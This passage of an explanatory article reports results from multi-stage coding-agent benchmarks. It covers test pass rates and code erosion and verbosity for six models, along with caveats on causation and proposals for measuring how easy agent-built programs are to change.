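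Verbosity is the share of lines that are either copies of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Unlike a line count, it doesn't rise just because a program does more. These are the results for six of the 15 models:

| Model | Stages passing all tests | Stages passing all their new tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
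| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

No model passed every stage of any problem. Scores in the first column are low partly because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so an uncorrected mistake in stage two makes every later stage fail too. The second column leaves out the repeated tests, and even so the best model failed more than 70% of stages.

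Erosion rose during 77% of the builds, and verbosity during 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less.

The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Orlanski and colleagues based many of the 137 patterns on wasteful code that agents had written, so the patterns may miss the ways people waste lines. The erosion comparison doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same general measure of complexity for agents' and people's code.

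Instructions to write clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third and also lowered initial erosion, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without them. The instructions also raised the cost of each stage by 12% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

These results don't establish that eroded code causes later failures. Across the 15 models, the correlation between erosion and the share of stages passing all tests is −0.47, so models with less eroded code tended to do better. Without GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, however, the correlation is about 0.1. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. Tangled code could be the reason, but a larger program also takes longer to read, and the later features may be harder.

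### What a single build leaves out

If a benchmark stopped after the first stage of the code-search problem, a program built to handle only Python would score as well as one with a separate, replaceable part for each language. Giving the agent all five stages at once wouldn't solve this, because it could then plan for every language from the start. A score for a single build therefore doesn't measure how well the program could be adapted to an unforeseen request.

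Results also depend on whether the agent can see its conversation from earlier stages. SlopCodeBench starts each stage without it, so the agent has to understand its old code by reading it, as a new programmer would. EvoWeb keeps the conversation, so an agent may remember why it organised the program a certain way even if the code doesn't make this clear. SlopCodeBench's method is the better test of whether someone else could take over the program.

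When a benchmark makes a series of requests, its tests need to be checked too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses a reference program with a saved version for every stage. The tests for a new feature must fail on the version just before the feature was added, and pass on the version that adds it and every later one. This rules out tests that pass without the feature and tests that a later request would contradict.

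An evaluator could measure how easy programs are to change by having one fixed agent add team accounts to link shorteners that different agents built, all of which pass the same test plans. The fixed agent would start each time with the same budget and no memory of how the programs were built. It would also add team accounts to a clean reference program. Differences in its success rate and cost would then reflect the code it had to work with, and comparing them with the erosion scores would show whether erosion predicts how hard a program is to change.
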